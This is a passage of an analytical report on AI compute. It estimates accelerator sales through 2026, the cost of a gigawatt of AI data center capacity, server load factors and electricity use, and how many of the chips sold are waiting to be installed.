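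Some of this agreement is luck. For the chips alone, his method implies 16.4 GW, which is 1.37 times Epoch's 12 GW. The final figures are closer because he multiplies by 2.15 for overhead, while Epoch multiplies by 2.5. His chip figure may be high because he had no specifications for Google's TPUs and other custom chips, which took up most of the 43% of packaging capacity that Nvidia and AMD did not use. He assumed that each wafer of those chips added as much power demand as a wafer of Nvidia's or AMD's. Even so, the difference is within the uncertainty of the chip counts, so the 30 GW estimate holds.

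### Growth through October 2026

Nvidia's sales have doubled since Huang gave his totals. NVIDIA (2026) reported data center revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to July 2026, up 18% on the previous quarter, which implies about $75.4 billion for that quarter. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) gives $107.6 billion for the quarter to October. The three quarters total about $272 billion, 2.1 times the $131.4 billion of the same nine months in 2025.

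Converting revenue into a chip count now requires a price for Rubin, which began shipping in the latest quarter. Rubin brought in $20 billion, according to Shilov (2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), but Blackwood notes that Nvidia disclosed neither shipments nor an average price. If all $20 billion came from GPUs, Nvidia sold 400,000 at $50,000 each or 250,000 at $80,000, both hypothetical prices.

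Blackwell sales are easier to estimate. If compute is still 84% of data center revenue, as it was in October 2025, Nvidia earned $222 billion from compute hardware in the nine months, excluding software and cloud. Subtracting Rubin's $20 billion leaves about $202 billion, or 4.7 million GPUs at the GB300's midpoint price. The range of prices in the table gives 4.1 to 5.3 million. Nvidia therefore sold more Blackwell GPUs in these nine months than in total up to October 2025, even using Huang's count for the earlier period.

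TSMC's packaging capacity can support 4.7 million Blackwell GPUs. Analysts put its CoWoS capacity at about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 100,000 at the end of 2026. Interpolating between those estimates, I calculate that TSMC could process roughly 710,000 wafers in the period when it would have packaged these chips. At 14 packages per wafer, the GPUs would use 47% of those wafers, close to Nvidia's 48% share in 2024. At seven per wafer, they would use 95%, leaving almost nothing for Nvidia's Rubin chips or for Google, Amazon and AMD.

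The calculation depends on Nvidia's reported revenue being accurate. *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette* (Estrada, 2026) reports that US securities regulators are investigating the company's accounting, though the focus of the investigation is unclear and no one has established wrongdoing. Nvidia has also backed loans to startups that buy its chips. That makes it harder to judge how much demand would exist without Nvidia's help, but it doesn't change the count, since the chips still ship.

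The 4.7 million Blackwell GPUs count as 2.53 H100e each, or 11.9 million in total, and Rubin adds 2.2 to 3.5 million. Nvidia therefore sold 14 to 15 million H100e in nine months, about as much as all makers combined had sold by the end of 2025. Shipments of Google's TPUs are growing faster, from a smaller base. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100e, twice the computing capacity it shipped the quarter before.

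According to Epoch AI, the installed base of accelerators has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, while annual additions of new capacity are doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5 times a year. The growth rate for the installed base is probably inflated, because Epoch's data start in 2022 and leave out older chips, which makes the early totals too small.

Using the wrong growth rate changes the answer noticeably. If the base reached 15 million H100e at the end of 2025 after growing 3.3 times in a year, 10.5 million of that was new. If additions then grew 2.5 times, they would total 26 million in 2026, and the base would reach 41 million by the end of the year. Applying the base's 3.3 times growth for another year would instead give 50 million.

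Sales so far suggest at least the lower figure. Nine months of Nvidia sales and Google's two latest quarters already bring the total to about 32 million. That excludes Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the last two months of the year. Nvidia has also forecast revenue of $130 billion for its current quarter.

Power demand is growing fast, though more slowly than computing capacity. Based on the IT watts per GPU in the previous section's table, Nvidia GPUs sold from February to October 2026 need 11 to 12 GW of IT power. At 1.3 watts of facility power per watt of IT power, that is about 15 GW, or half of what all accelerators sold through 2025 need.

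## What does a gigawatt of AI data center cost?

Published estimates of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center range from about $30 billion to $60 billion, mostly because they use different definitions of a gigawatt and cover different chips. Estimates for Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300) range from $30 billion to $41 billion when converted to facility power.

### What each figure counts

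The research firm Bernstein estimated in late 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs $35 billion. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), Investing.com's report on the estimate, each 72-GPU GB200 rack accounts for $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. At that price, $35 billion covers about 5,900 racks, and a gigawatt split among them is 169 kW each. A rack draws 132 kW, so Bernstein's gigawatt is facility power.

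Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for IT hardware and $14 billion is for land, construction, cooling and electrical equipment. Dividing by Epoch's usual overhead factors (44 ÷ 1.14 ÷ 1.3) gives $29.7 billion per gigawatt of facility power, which rounds to the $30 billion used earlier.

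In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates a cost of $41 billion per gigawatt of facility power, based on a 200 MW campus with GB300 racks. The campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for IT equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for new power infrastructure.

Bernstein's update in *AI Value Chain* (Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) raises the GB200 figure to $40.5 billion and gives a figure of $47.3 billion for Nvidia's Rubin generation.

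| Estimate | Chips | Published figure | Per GW of facility power | Per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, late 2025 | GB200 | $35 billion per GW of facility power | $35 billion | $40 billion |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | Typical AI site | $44 billion per GW of server power | $30 billion | $39 billion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | GB300 | $41 billion per GW of facility power | $41 billion | $49 billion |
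| Rasgon and colleagues, June 2026 | GB200 | $40.5 billion per GW of facility power | $40.5 billion | $47 billion |
| Rasgon and colleagues, June 2026 | Rubin | $47.3 billion per GW of facility power | $47.3 billion | $54 billion |
| Nvidia, August 2025 | Unclear | $50–60 billion | Unclear | Unclear |

All the estimates except Nvidia's cover servers, networking, buildings, cooling and power equipment. The last column uses each analyst's own overhead factors.

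The two 2025 estimates, Bernstein's $35 billion and Epoch's $30 billion, differ almost entirely because of overhead. Bernstein assumes that racks use 78% of a site's power, while Epoch's factors imply 67%. Per gigawatt of server power, the estimates are $45 billion and $44 billion. These totals are close partly by chance, because Bernstein's includes $26 billion for hardware and $19 billion for infrastructure, while Epoch's includes $30 billion and $14 billion.

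Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is probably a little high. He divides all 167 MW of his campus's IT power among 1,170 racks, leaving none for switches and storage outside the racks. Applying Epoch's factor of 1.14 would cut the count to about 1,030 racks and the cost to $38 billion per gigawatt. His March draft also put the IT equipment at $5.6 billion, but by assuming that 70% of the 200 MW served GPUs at $40 million per megawatt. He gave the same total a different explanation, so the two versions don't independently confirm it.

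Nvidia's estimate of $50–60 billion is too high for a gigawatt of facility power running GB200s, since the top of the range is 1.5 times Bernstein's higher figure. It fits better as a cost per gigawatt of IT power, where Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate becomes $49 billion and Bernstein's Rubin estimate becomes $54 billion. Bernstein's explanation was that Nvidia was looking ahead to more expensive chips. The Information reports a more cautious estimate from Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion.

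Some figures leave out the servers. The March draft describes Meta's Hyperion project as about 2 GW for around $30 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein estimates the same cost per gigawatt for buildings, power and cooling alone, so the $30 billion almost certainly excludes the chips.

Other figures only appear to be independent estimates. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers, put the cost at $47 billion per gigawatt, with 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. All three numbers are identical to Bernstein's.

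### Rebuilding the cost from the rack

The cost can also be worked out from its parts:

cost per gigawatt = accelerators per gigawatt × rack cost per accelerator + cost outside the racks

Data center operators told Bernstein that costs outside the racks are $12–15 billion per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh's $13 billion falls in that range. Epoch's $14 billion per gigawatt of server power converts to $9.4 billion per gigawatt of facility power, which is below the range. The calculations below use $12–15 billion.

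A gigawatt of facility power runs 342,000 to 399,000 GB200 GPUs, depending on cooling. At Bernstein's 2025 price of $3.4 million per rack, or $47,200 per GPU, the racks cost $16–19 billion and the whole site costs $28–34 billion. At the June 2026 price of $4.3 million per rack, or $59,700 per GPU, the site costs $32–39 billion. Epoch's $30 billion per gigawatt of server power works out to $55,000 per GPU, between those two per-GPU prices.

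The two Bernstein estimates are for the same rack. Most of the $0.9 million increase is flash storage, which went from $60,000–90,000 per rack (1–1.5% of total spending) to $832,000. Flash prices rose more than elevenfold between April 2023 and May 2026, according to Rasgon and colleagues. Forecasters therefore need to state when the equipment was bought as well as which chip it contains.

A gigawatt powers 322,000 to 376,000 GB300 GPUs. Van Nieuwerburgh prices each rack at $4 million, or $55,600 per GPU, and his full IT budget is $66,500 per GPU. The total cost of the gigawatt is $30–40 billion.

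**H100.** Rasgon and colleagues put a gigawatt of H100s at $37 billion, but their power figures are too low. They assign 41 kW to a rack of 64 GPUs, or 641 watts each, which is less than the 700-watt TDP of the chip alone. They then double this to 82 kW to cover the rest of the facility. The rack's eight servers alone need 82 kW, so their gigawatt covers only the servers. A gigawatt of facility power supports 491,000 to 573,000 H100s. At their price of $31,700 per GPU, including the server, the racks cost $16–18 billion and the site $28–33 billion.

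Bernstein estimates that a Rubin rack costs $9.1 million. The GPUs account for $4.0 million of that, at $55,000 each excluding their memory. Memory and storage add $3.2 million, and networking adds $1.3 million. The rest covers CPUs, cooling, power delivery and the chassis.

Morgan Stanley's estimate for the same rack is $7.8 million, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*. Memory accounts for about $1.2 million of the $1.3 million difference from Bernstein's estimate. Bernstein assumes that the price of HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, will rise from about $17 to $53 per gigabyte in 2027 and that Nvidia will pass the increase on to customers. If the price stayed at $17, Bernstein's estimate would be about $8.3 million.

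A gigawatt can power 199,000 to 232,000 Rubin GPUs if every rack draws its full rated power. At Morgan Stanley's and Bernstein's prices, the racks cost $22–29 billion and the whole site, including racks, costs $34–44 billion. Bernstein's own total is higher, at $47 billion, because it assumes less overhead, which leaves enough power for 256,000 GPUs.

MaxLPS, Nvidia's method of running more GPUs on the same power, would raise the cost per gigawatt considerably. At Nvidia's illustrative 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt, the racks would cost $43–51 billion and the whole site $55–66 billion. A company that adopts it would appear to be overpaying per gigawatt because it is buying more chips for the same power.

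Newer chips raise the cost of a gigawatt but lower the cost of computing. The ranges above imply that one H100e, including the building, costs about $57,000 in an H100 site, $33,000–38,000 in a GB200 site and $19,000–22,000 in a Rubin site.

**Custom chips.** Bernstein estimated the cost of a site with custom accelerators by lowering the chip supplier's gross margin from 70% to about 50%. Investing.com's report gives the result both as a 19% saving in total capex and as 19% more racks for the same money, which are different quantities. GPUs make up 39% of capex, and 30% of that, or 11.7% of capex, is production cost. At a 50% margin, the chips would sell for twice their production cost, or 23.4% of the original capex. The saving is therefore 16%, which buys 19% more racks. Taking 16% off the GB200 range gives $24–33 billion per gigawatt. This estimate is rough because it assumes that custom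 chips cost as much to make and use as much power as GB200s.

### What chip suppliers earn per gigawatt

Suppliers sell different parts of a data center, so their revenue per gigawatt varies. Nvidia's data center revenue from February to October 2026 was about $272 billion, and the GPUs it sold in that period need about 15 GW of facility power, so its revenue was about $18 billion per gigawatt. In Bernstein's GB200 rack, the GPUs, CPUs, memory and networking cost $3.3 million, or $19 billion per gigawatt. The gap ratio is 1.07, so Bernstein's rack prices are consistent with Nvidia's revenue.

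Figures for Broadcom, which designs and supplies custom accelerators for Google, OpenAI and others, are harder to reconcile. Investing.com's report puts the opportunity for Broadcom and AMD at roughly $15–20 billion per gigawatt. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, from June 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, plans to ship "about 10 GW" in 2027, not more than 10, and expects AI chip revenue "in excess of $100 billion" in fiscal 2027. That implies around $10 billion per gigawatt, much less than Investing.com's range.

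Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at TD Cowen, raised the same problem on the call. At $15–20 billion per gigawatt, 10 GW would bring in $150–200 billion. Tan replied that revenue per gigawatt would rise with each generation of chips, but that didn't explain the gap. Earlier in the call, he had described dollars per gigawatt as "relatively stable".

Part of the gap exists because the $100 billion was a minimum. By September, Tan was forecasting about $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The $115 billion forecast raises the 2027 figure to $11.5 billion per gigawatt.

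The difference between fiscal and calendar years may explain some of the remaining gap. Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November, and Tan expects most of the 10 GW to ship late in 2027. If he meant calendar 2027, the matching revenue is ten months of fiscal 2027 and two of fiscal 2028. At each fiscal year's average monthly revenue, that comes to $134 billion, or $13.4 billion per gigawatt, still below $15 billion.

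The rest of the gap arises because Broadcom sells only some of the hardware. The $15–20 billion is the total a supplier could sell per gigawatt. In Bernstein's 2025 breakdown, GPUs, ordinary processors and networking make up 55% of capex, or $19 billion. Tan told analysts that Broadcom sells only chips, not racks, and CRN notes that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers either.

Bernstein's cost figures allow a rough check of Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt. The GPUs in a gigawatt of GB200s cost $12.5 billion without memory, and cutting the margin from 70% to 50% reduces this to $7.5 billion. Custom accelerators were 73% of Broadcom's AI revenue in its latest quarter, and nearly all the rest was networking. At that share, $7.5 billion of accelerators would mean about $10.3 billion in total AI revenue per gigawatt. This is close to the $10–11.5 billion implied by Tan's forecasts, so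 those forecasts hold. The $15–20 billion figure holds only if it describes the whole market rather than Broadcom's revenue.

In September, Tan also forecast $350 billion of chip shipments over two years while discussing 30 GW of planned capacity. Dividing $350 billion by 30 GW gives $11.7 billion per gigawatt, but he added that customers might not deploy all 30 GW in that period. If he meant that some of the chips would also ship later, the $350 billion would cover less than 30 GW, and revenue per gigawatt would be higher.

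In June, Broadcom and its investment partners closed a $35 billion financing tranche for a 1 GW Anthropic deployment. That is three times Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt, so it can't be the price of Broadcom's chips alone. It could cover complete systems, with memory, servers and perhaps buildings, since it is only slightly above the $24–33 billion range for a whole site with custom chips.

### Cost per year

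Companies that rent computing, and AI labs that budget for it, often use annual costs. Epoch AI estimates that a hyperscaler's data center with 1 GW of IT power and GB200 racks has a total annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the site. Its earlier model, of a 100 MW site with H100s, gave $10.8 million per megawatt.

Most of the annual cost is the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. Epoch multiplies each purchase by a capital recovery factor, the share of the price that the owner has to earn back each year to cover both the purchase and the cost of the money tied up in it:

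capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the annual cost of capital and n is the life in years. Epoch's factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building.

Servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, according to Epoch's data center database, which comes to 26 × 0.24 = $6.2 billion a year. Electricity for one gigawatt of IT power costs about $0.6 billion a year at a PUE of 1.14, an average utilization of 71% and 8.34 cents per kWh. That leaves about $1.7 billion a year for the building, maintenance, taxes and smaller items.

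The life of the chips affects the annual cost far more than the price of electricity does. At an 8% cost of capital, a three-year life gives a capital recovery factor of 0.39, so the hardware costs $10.1 billion a year and the whole site $12.4 billion. A seven-year life lowers the factor to 0.19, the hardware cost to $5.0 billion and the site cost to $7.3 billion. Epoch's results are close, at about $13 billion a year for three years and $7 billion for seven.

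Companies disagree about how long chips last. Google and the cloud company CoreWeave depreciate servers over six years, Amazon over five and Nebius, another cloud company, over four. Rasgon and colleagues think owners will run old GPUs for as long as possible while computing is scarce. But if power or space runs out first, owners may have to unplug old chips to make room for new ones. Rubin GPUs provide about twice as much computing per gigawatt as GB200s, so an owner short of power has a strong reason to replace GB200s early.

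Rasgon and colleagues calculate Rubin's annual cost by dividing the full $47.3 billion by six years, which gives $7.9 billion. This overstates the annual cost by treating the building as if it lasted only six years, but understates it by ignoring the cost of capital. Applying Epoch's factors to their Rubin costs gives about $11.7 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power, before maintenance and taxes. Their annual electricity cost of $1.3 billion is about twice Epoch's because they assume 15 cents per kWh and continuous full power.

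### Ranges for checking forecasts

A figure of $10–15 billion per gigawatt in a forecast could be the annual cost of a site, the cost of a building without servers, or a chip supplier's revenue. Only the full cost of construction and equipment can be compared with total data center capex. The table gives that cost per gigawatt of facility power, combining the calculations above with the published estimates for each chip. The cost per gigawatt of IT power is about 1.3 times as high.

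| Chips | Range per GW of facility power | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $28–33 billion | $30 billion |
| GB200 bought in 2025 | $28–35 billion | $31 billion |
| GB200 or GB300 bought in 2026 | $30–41 billion | $36 billion |
| Rubin, full rack rating | $34–47 billion | $40 billion |
| Rubin, with MaxLPS | $55–66 billion | $60 billion |
| Custom accelerators | $24–33 billion | $28 billion |

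The custom accelerator range is the least certain because it is based on a single assumption about profit margins. The Rubin ranges depend on memory prices in 2027.

Forecasts differ on what a gigawatt will cost after Rubin. Rasgon and colleagues expect the cost to keep rising. Their totals rise 17% from GB200 to Rubin, although their text gives 9%, and more than half of the increase is memory and storage. On Broadcom's June call, the analyst Ben Reitzes recalled Huang saying that the total would go from fifty-something billion dollars toward $100 billion. Tan expected little change, because more expensive chips also use more power, so fewer fit in a gigawatt. Bernstein's prices suggest that Huang is right about the direction, since rack cost per kilowatt rises 27% from GB200 to Rubin. But they don't support a doubling unless operators also fit many more chips into each gigawatt, as MaxLPS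 is meant to allow.

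## How much electricity do the chips actually use?

AI servers probably draw about 60% of their rated power, averaged over a year. Published assumptions range from about 40% to 96%. Operators disclose little about how much power they use, and analysts use "utilization" for three different quantities.

### Three meanings of utilization

Occupancy is the share of time that a chip has work assigned to it. In a 2025 news story that Smith and colleagues cite, Google claimed "100% utilization" for eight-year-old TPUs, almost certainly meaning that every chip had a job. Load factor is equipment's average power draw as a share of its rated power. Fraction of peak speed is a chip's actual arithmetic rate as a share of its maximum rate.

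Occupancy, power draw and arithmetic use can differ widely for the same chip. A GPU waiting for data from other GPUs is occupied but draws less than full power and does no arithmetic. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the load of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

Converting gigawatts to terawatt-hours requires the load factor, and converting chips to training compute requires the fraction of peak speed. Occupancy matters directly to companies that rent out chips by the hour. To use it for an energy estimate, an analyst also has to know how much power a server draws when busy and when idle:

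load factor = occupancy × busy draw + (1 − occupancy) × idle draw

Both draws are shares of rated power. Smith and colleagues use this formula but replace occupancy with the share of time a server is fully active.

### Evidence on the load factor

The best public measurements of how much power busy servers draw come from Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*. They combined readings from an eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with data from a cloud company that had trained benchmark models on one or more such servers. The servers are rated at 10.2 kW, but even the most intensive training averaged no more than 76% of that, or 7.8 kW. Smith and colleagues' figure for idle draw, 20% of rated power, comes from the Brookhaven measurements.

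A yearly load factor of 76% is close to a ceiling, because clusters also have failures, maintenance and gaps between jobs. In *Gen AI power consumption surges higher faster*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, Bizo (2025) puts average utilization at about 70% even for training, and thinks this is generous because many cloud companies have spare capacity. With 70% occupancy, the formula gives 0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 20% = 59%.

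Epoch AI multiplies IT power directly by 71%, the average of four estimates that the energy researcher Tyler Norris collected. That is correct if the four estimates are load factors. If they are occupancy rates, the formula converts 71% to a load factor of 60%.

Smith and colleagues' assumptions imply a much lower figure. They assume that training servers are active 80% of the time, and that servers answering user requests (inference) will be active only 20% of the time in 2030. Their 2024 study used 40% for inference. They lowered it after industry experts explained that operators buy enough servers for the busiest hours, which leaves many idle at other times, but they found no measurements to confirm the new value.

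With Newkirk and colleagues' 76%, the load factor is 65% for training servers and 31% for inference servers. The average is about 40% in 2026 and falls to 38% by 2030, when Smith and colleagues expect training to account for a fifth of AI server power. The same calculation for their case with busier inference servers and a higher idle draw gives 48%, which is 28% higher and matches the increase they report.

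Idle draw matters a lot at such low activity. Some of the experts thought it could reach 50% of rated power, because operators keep servers powered up to respond quickly. That alone would raise the load factor for inference from 31% to 55%.

The 40% also depends on the large number of servers in Smith and colleagues' model. Their data include about 5 million GPUs shipped in 2024, while Nvidia's revenue implies it sold about 4 million of its main AI GPUs worldwide. Applying their load factor to a smaller chip count would understate consumption.

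Other published figures divide by something other than the rated power of the servers:

- Smith and colleagues' 50% is the share of a data center's grid connection that it uses, and operators request large connections to allow for backup and maintenance.
- Gartner (2026), a market research firm, puts data centers of all kinds at 447 TWh and 104 GW in 2025. That is a load factor of 49%, close to Smith and colleagues' figure.
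- For giant sites, Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) gives a likely range of 50–80% of power capacity. The range depends partly on how much of the building holds running equipment.
- US utilities assume 96% for new load, according to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*. John Wilson of the consultancy Grid Strategies calls this unrealistic, since even AI data centers need downtime for maintenance.

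Grid planners usually define load factor as a site's average demand divided by its peak demand, which gives a higher number than dividing by its capacity. A site that peaks at 75% of its capacity and averages 80% of its peak uses 60% of its capacity on average.

Rahkonen (2026), in *IT power utilization thresholds can incentivize server efficiency*, considers a proposed French rule that would limit a tax incentive to data centers using at least 55% of their maximum IT power. He thinks few if any data centers would qualify if "maximum" means the equipment's nameplate rating. He also found that ordinary servers with power-saving features switched on were more likely to fall below 55% even though they did more work per watt, so a low load factor isn't a sign of waste.

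For a fleet of accelerators, 60% is a reasonable central load factor, with 40% and 76% as the limits. At 60%, Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW of facility power corresponds to 126 TWh a year, less than half the 263 TWh that 30 GW would use running continuously. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 30 GW of facility power is 21 GW of IT power, which draws 12.6 GW on average. Multiplying that average by the yearly average PUE of 1.145 and 8,760 hours gives 126 TWh.

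### Do the published totals fit the chips sold?

Chips sold through 2025 need 21 GW of IT power, but many of them arrived late in that year. Annual consumption depends on the average fleet during the year:

average fleet = (end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start)

Gartner puts growth in AI servers' electricity consumption at 84% in both 2025 and 2026. If the fleet's IT power grew steadily at the same percentage rate, it would average 16 GW in 2025 and 29 GW in 2026, and reach about 39 GW at the end of 2026.

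Dividing a published average draw by the average fleet gives the estimate's implied load factor. The chip counts are uncertain by about 1.5×, the overhead between chip and IT power by 1.2×, and the load factor by 1.35×, for a combined uncertainty of 1.7×. An estimate therefore passes if its implied load factor is between 35% and 100%. This is a loose test, but some estimates still fail it.

| Estimate | IT electricity | Average draw | Load factor needed | Verdict |
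|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2025 | 95 TWh | 10.8 GW | 69% | Holds |
| Gartner, 2026 | 175 TWh | 20.0 GW | 69% | Holds |
| Gartner, 2027 | 258 TWh | 29.5 GW | 62% or less | Holds |
| IEA, 2025 | 85–104 TWh | 9.7–11.9 GW | 62–76% | Holds |
| IEA, 2026 | 110–155 TWh | 12.6–17.7 GW | 43–61% | Holds |
| Bizo, 2025 | 29 TWh | 3.3 GW | 21% | Holds on one reading |
| Bizo, 2026 | 63 TWh | 7.2 GW | 25% | Fails |

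**Gartner.** At Epoch's 71%, the chips sold through 2025 would draw 15 GW, 5 GW less than Gartner's figure for 2026. Closing the gap would take another 7 GW of IT power, averaged over the year. Nvidia's GPUs sold from February to October would account for about 6 GW of that if each one began running on the day it was sold, and other makers' chips could account for the rest.

However, Gartner's 2026 figure is hard to reconcile with chips sitting idle for months after their sale. If chips started work three months after being sold, the fleet would average 25 GW and need a load factor of 81% to match the figure, higher than Newkirk and colleagues measured during intensive training. A six-month delay would require 94%. If delays are that long, either more chips have been sold than Epoch estimates or Gartner's figure is too high.

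The needed load factor also rises, from 69% to 79%, if Gartner's "AI-optimized servers" category leaves out network switches and storage, because Epoch's factor of 1.14 for equipment outside the servers then has to be removed. Gartner seems likely to leave them out, since its separate category for cooling and other infrastructure equals 53% of server consumption, more than cooling and power losses normally take. On the other hand, Gartner may include AI servers without accelerators, which Epoch doesn't count, and that would lower the needed load factor.

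The 2025 result depends on how fast the fleet grew. IT power grew more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. If it had grown as fast as Epoch's measure of computing capacity, by a factor of 3.3 that year, the fleet would have averaged only 12 GW and the load factor would have had to be 88%.

If the fleet starts 2027 at 39 GW and grows by as much as it did in 2026, it would average 47 GW over the year. Gartner's forecast of 258 TWh would then imply a load factor of 62%, or less if sales keep growing. At a load factor of 71%, the forecast would imply that operators add only about 6 GW of IT power in 2027, roughly a third of the 2026 additions. The forecast is therefore low unless the load factor is nearer 60% or many chips enter service long after they are sold.

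Gartner's figure for the United States is harder to defend. Tom's Hardware reports it as about 204 TWh for all data centers in 2026. Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh for 2024, followed by growth of 22% and 29%, which makes 302 TWh in 2026, or 1.5 times Gartner's figure. Cutting their figure by 20%, the most pessimistic adjustment they make for 2030, still leaves 242 TWh. Gartner also has world consumption rising 46% from 2024 to 2026, but 204 TWh would be only 6% more than Smith and colleagues' US figure for 2024. The US figure fails the consistency check unless Gartner counts far fewer facilities.

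The IEA estimated that data centers of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, compared with Gartner's 447 TWh. Steady growth to the IEA's 2030 projection would give 555 TWh in 2026, close to Gartner's 565 TWh. The similar totals are weak evidence about AI's electricity use, since conventional servers, cooling and other equipment account for most of both.

The table's figures for AI servers come from an earlier IEA projection. *Energy demand from AI* projects that total consumption will rise from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, an increase of 530 TWh. Servers with accelerators account for "almost half" of the increase, or about 250–265 TWh, and their consumption grows 30% a year. Six years of 30% growth multiplies consumption by 4.83, so the increase is 3.83 times the 2024 level, which must have been 65–69 TWh.

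Growth of 30% a year from there gives 85–90 TWh in 2025 and 110–117 TWh in 2026. But the agency later reported that electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025. At that rate in both years, accelerated servers would use 98–104 TWh in 2025 and 146–155 TWh in 2026. The higher estimate fits chip sales better because it implies a load factor of about 60% in 2026. The lower estimate implies either a load factor of about 45%, or one of 60% with a delay of roughly five months between sale and use.

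**Uptime Institute.** Bizo's projections of 5 GW by the end of 2025 and 38 TWh are consistent only if the 38 TWh is the electricity used during that year. He estimated that generative AI drew 2.5 GW of IT power worldwide at the end of March 2025. A straight line through the two power figures averages 3.3 GW for the year, which comes to 38 TWh at his PUE. He expected the draw to grow by about 1.1 GW each quarter from the start of 2026. His GW figures are estimates of power drawn, not capacity.

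An average of 3.3 GW is only 21% of the rated power of the 2025 fleet, about what the servers would draw if they sat idle all year. But Bizo modeled only generative AI, based on shipments of Nvidia GPUs, and companies also use accelerators for other work, such as ranking advertisements. Jensen Huang's totals for October 2025 were 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell packages, which need about 12 GW of IT power. Bizo's line gives a load of 4.4 GW by then, or 36% of the 12 GW. This is near the 40% implied by Smith and colleagues, so the 2025 estimate holds if it covers only Nvidia's chips.

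Even on the narrower reading, the projection is too low for 2026. The GPUs Nvidia sold from February to October need 11 to 12 GW of IT power, or nearly 4 GW a quarter. At a 60% load factor, they would add about 2.3 GW of load each quarter, twice Bizo's 1.1 GW. The load factor would have to be 29% to match his figure. He made the projection in May 2025, before Nvidia's sales doubled.

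## Have the chips that were sold been switched on?

Most of the chips sold have probably been switched on. But accelerators take months to get from the factory into a working data center, and sales are growing so fast that even a normal delay leaves many chips waiting. With a three-month delay, about 6 GW of roughly 39 GW of IT equipment would be sold but not yet running at the end of 2026. Some critics think the backlog is far larger.

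Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry, makes the most detailed case that many of the chips sold are not yet running. In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), he argues that almost all of Nvidia's revenue growth comes from speculative purchases by hyperscalers and smaller AI cloud companies ("neoclouds"), and that these buyers take years to install the GPUs.

Zitron's main example is Microsoft. In August 2026 he and the Guardian reported, from internal documents, that the company had about 2.2 million accelerators. He adds that they account for 1.993 GW and about $50 billion, and that most are H100s and H200s. In September Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had about 12 GW of data center capacity, of which only about 2 GW served AI chips. Yet Microsoft had said it added 2 GW of capacity in the year to September 2025 and about a gigawatt in each of three later quarters.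 Zitron concludes that most of the GPUs bought for the AI buildout are in storage.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the same problem in a late 2025 interview. PC Gamer's *If Microsoft can't source enough electricity to power all the AI GPUs* quotes him as saying he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He said he lacked power and finished buildings. Zitron also cites the unfinished construction on hyperscalers' balance sheets, but that category includes both half-built data centers and uninstalled servers, so it can't be used to count idle chips.

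### How many chips a normal delay leaves waiting

Epoch AI assumes that 0.5 to 2 quarters pass between the date Nvidia records a sale and the date the chip starts running, with a median of about one quarter. In that time, server makers build the GPUs into racks, and data center operators install, connect and test them.

The number of chips in transit depends on the delay and on how fast sales are growing. If annual sales grow by a factor of g and the delay is L years, then

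share of the past year's sales not yet running = (1 − g⁻ᴸ) ÷ (1 − 1/g)

The table applies this to the 18 GW of IT equipment that the previous section's estimates imply for 2026 sales, with g = 2.5.

| Delay from sale to use | Share of the year's sales not yet running | IT power waiting at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 18% | 3 GW |
| One quarter | 34% | 6 GW |
| Two quarters | 61% | 11 GW |

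With flat sales, a one-quarter delay would leave 4.5 GW waiting, so growth adds about a third to that amount. The growth factor of 2.5 is for computing capacity. Sales in gigawatts grow more slowly, by a factor of about 1.8, but using that factor only lowers the three results to 2.9, 5.5 and 10.3 GW.

If installation took two years, the only chips running at the end of 2026 would be those sold by the end of 2024, or about 11 GW of the 39 GW. Zitron's own evidence counts against a delay that long. He says the Microsoft fleet includes "a decent amount" of GB200s and GB300s. Nvidia started selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so Microsoft had those GPUs running within about 18 months of their sale. SpaceX's Colossus campuses had an estimated 110,000 GB300s by April 2026. Some buyers may still be much slower, but the usual delay can't be years.

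### Microsoft's 2.2 million accelerators

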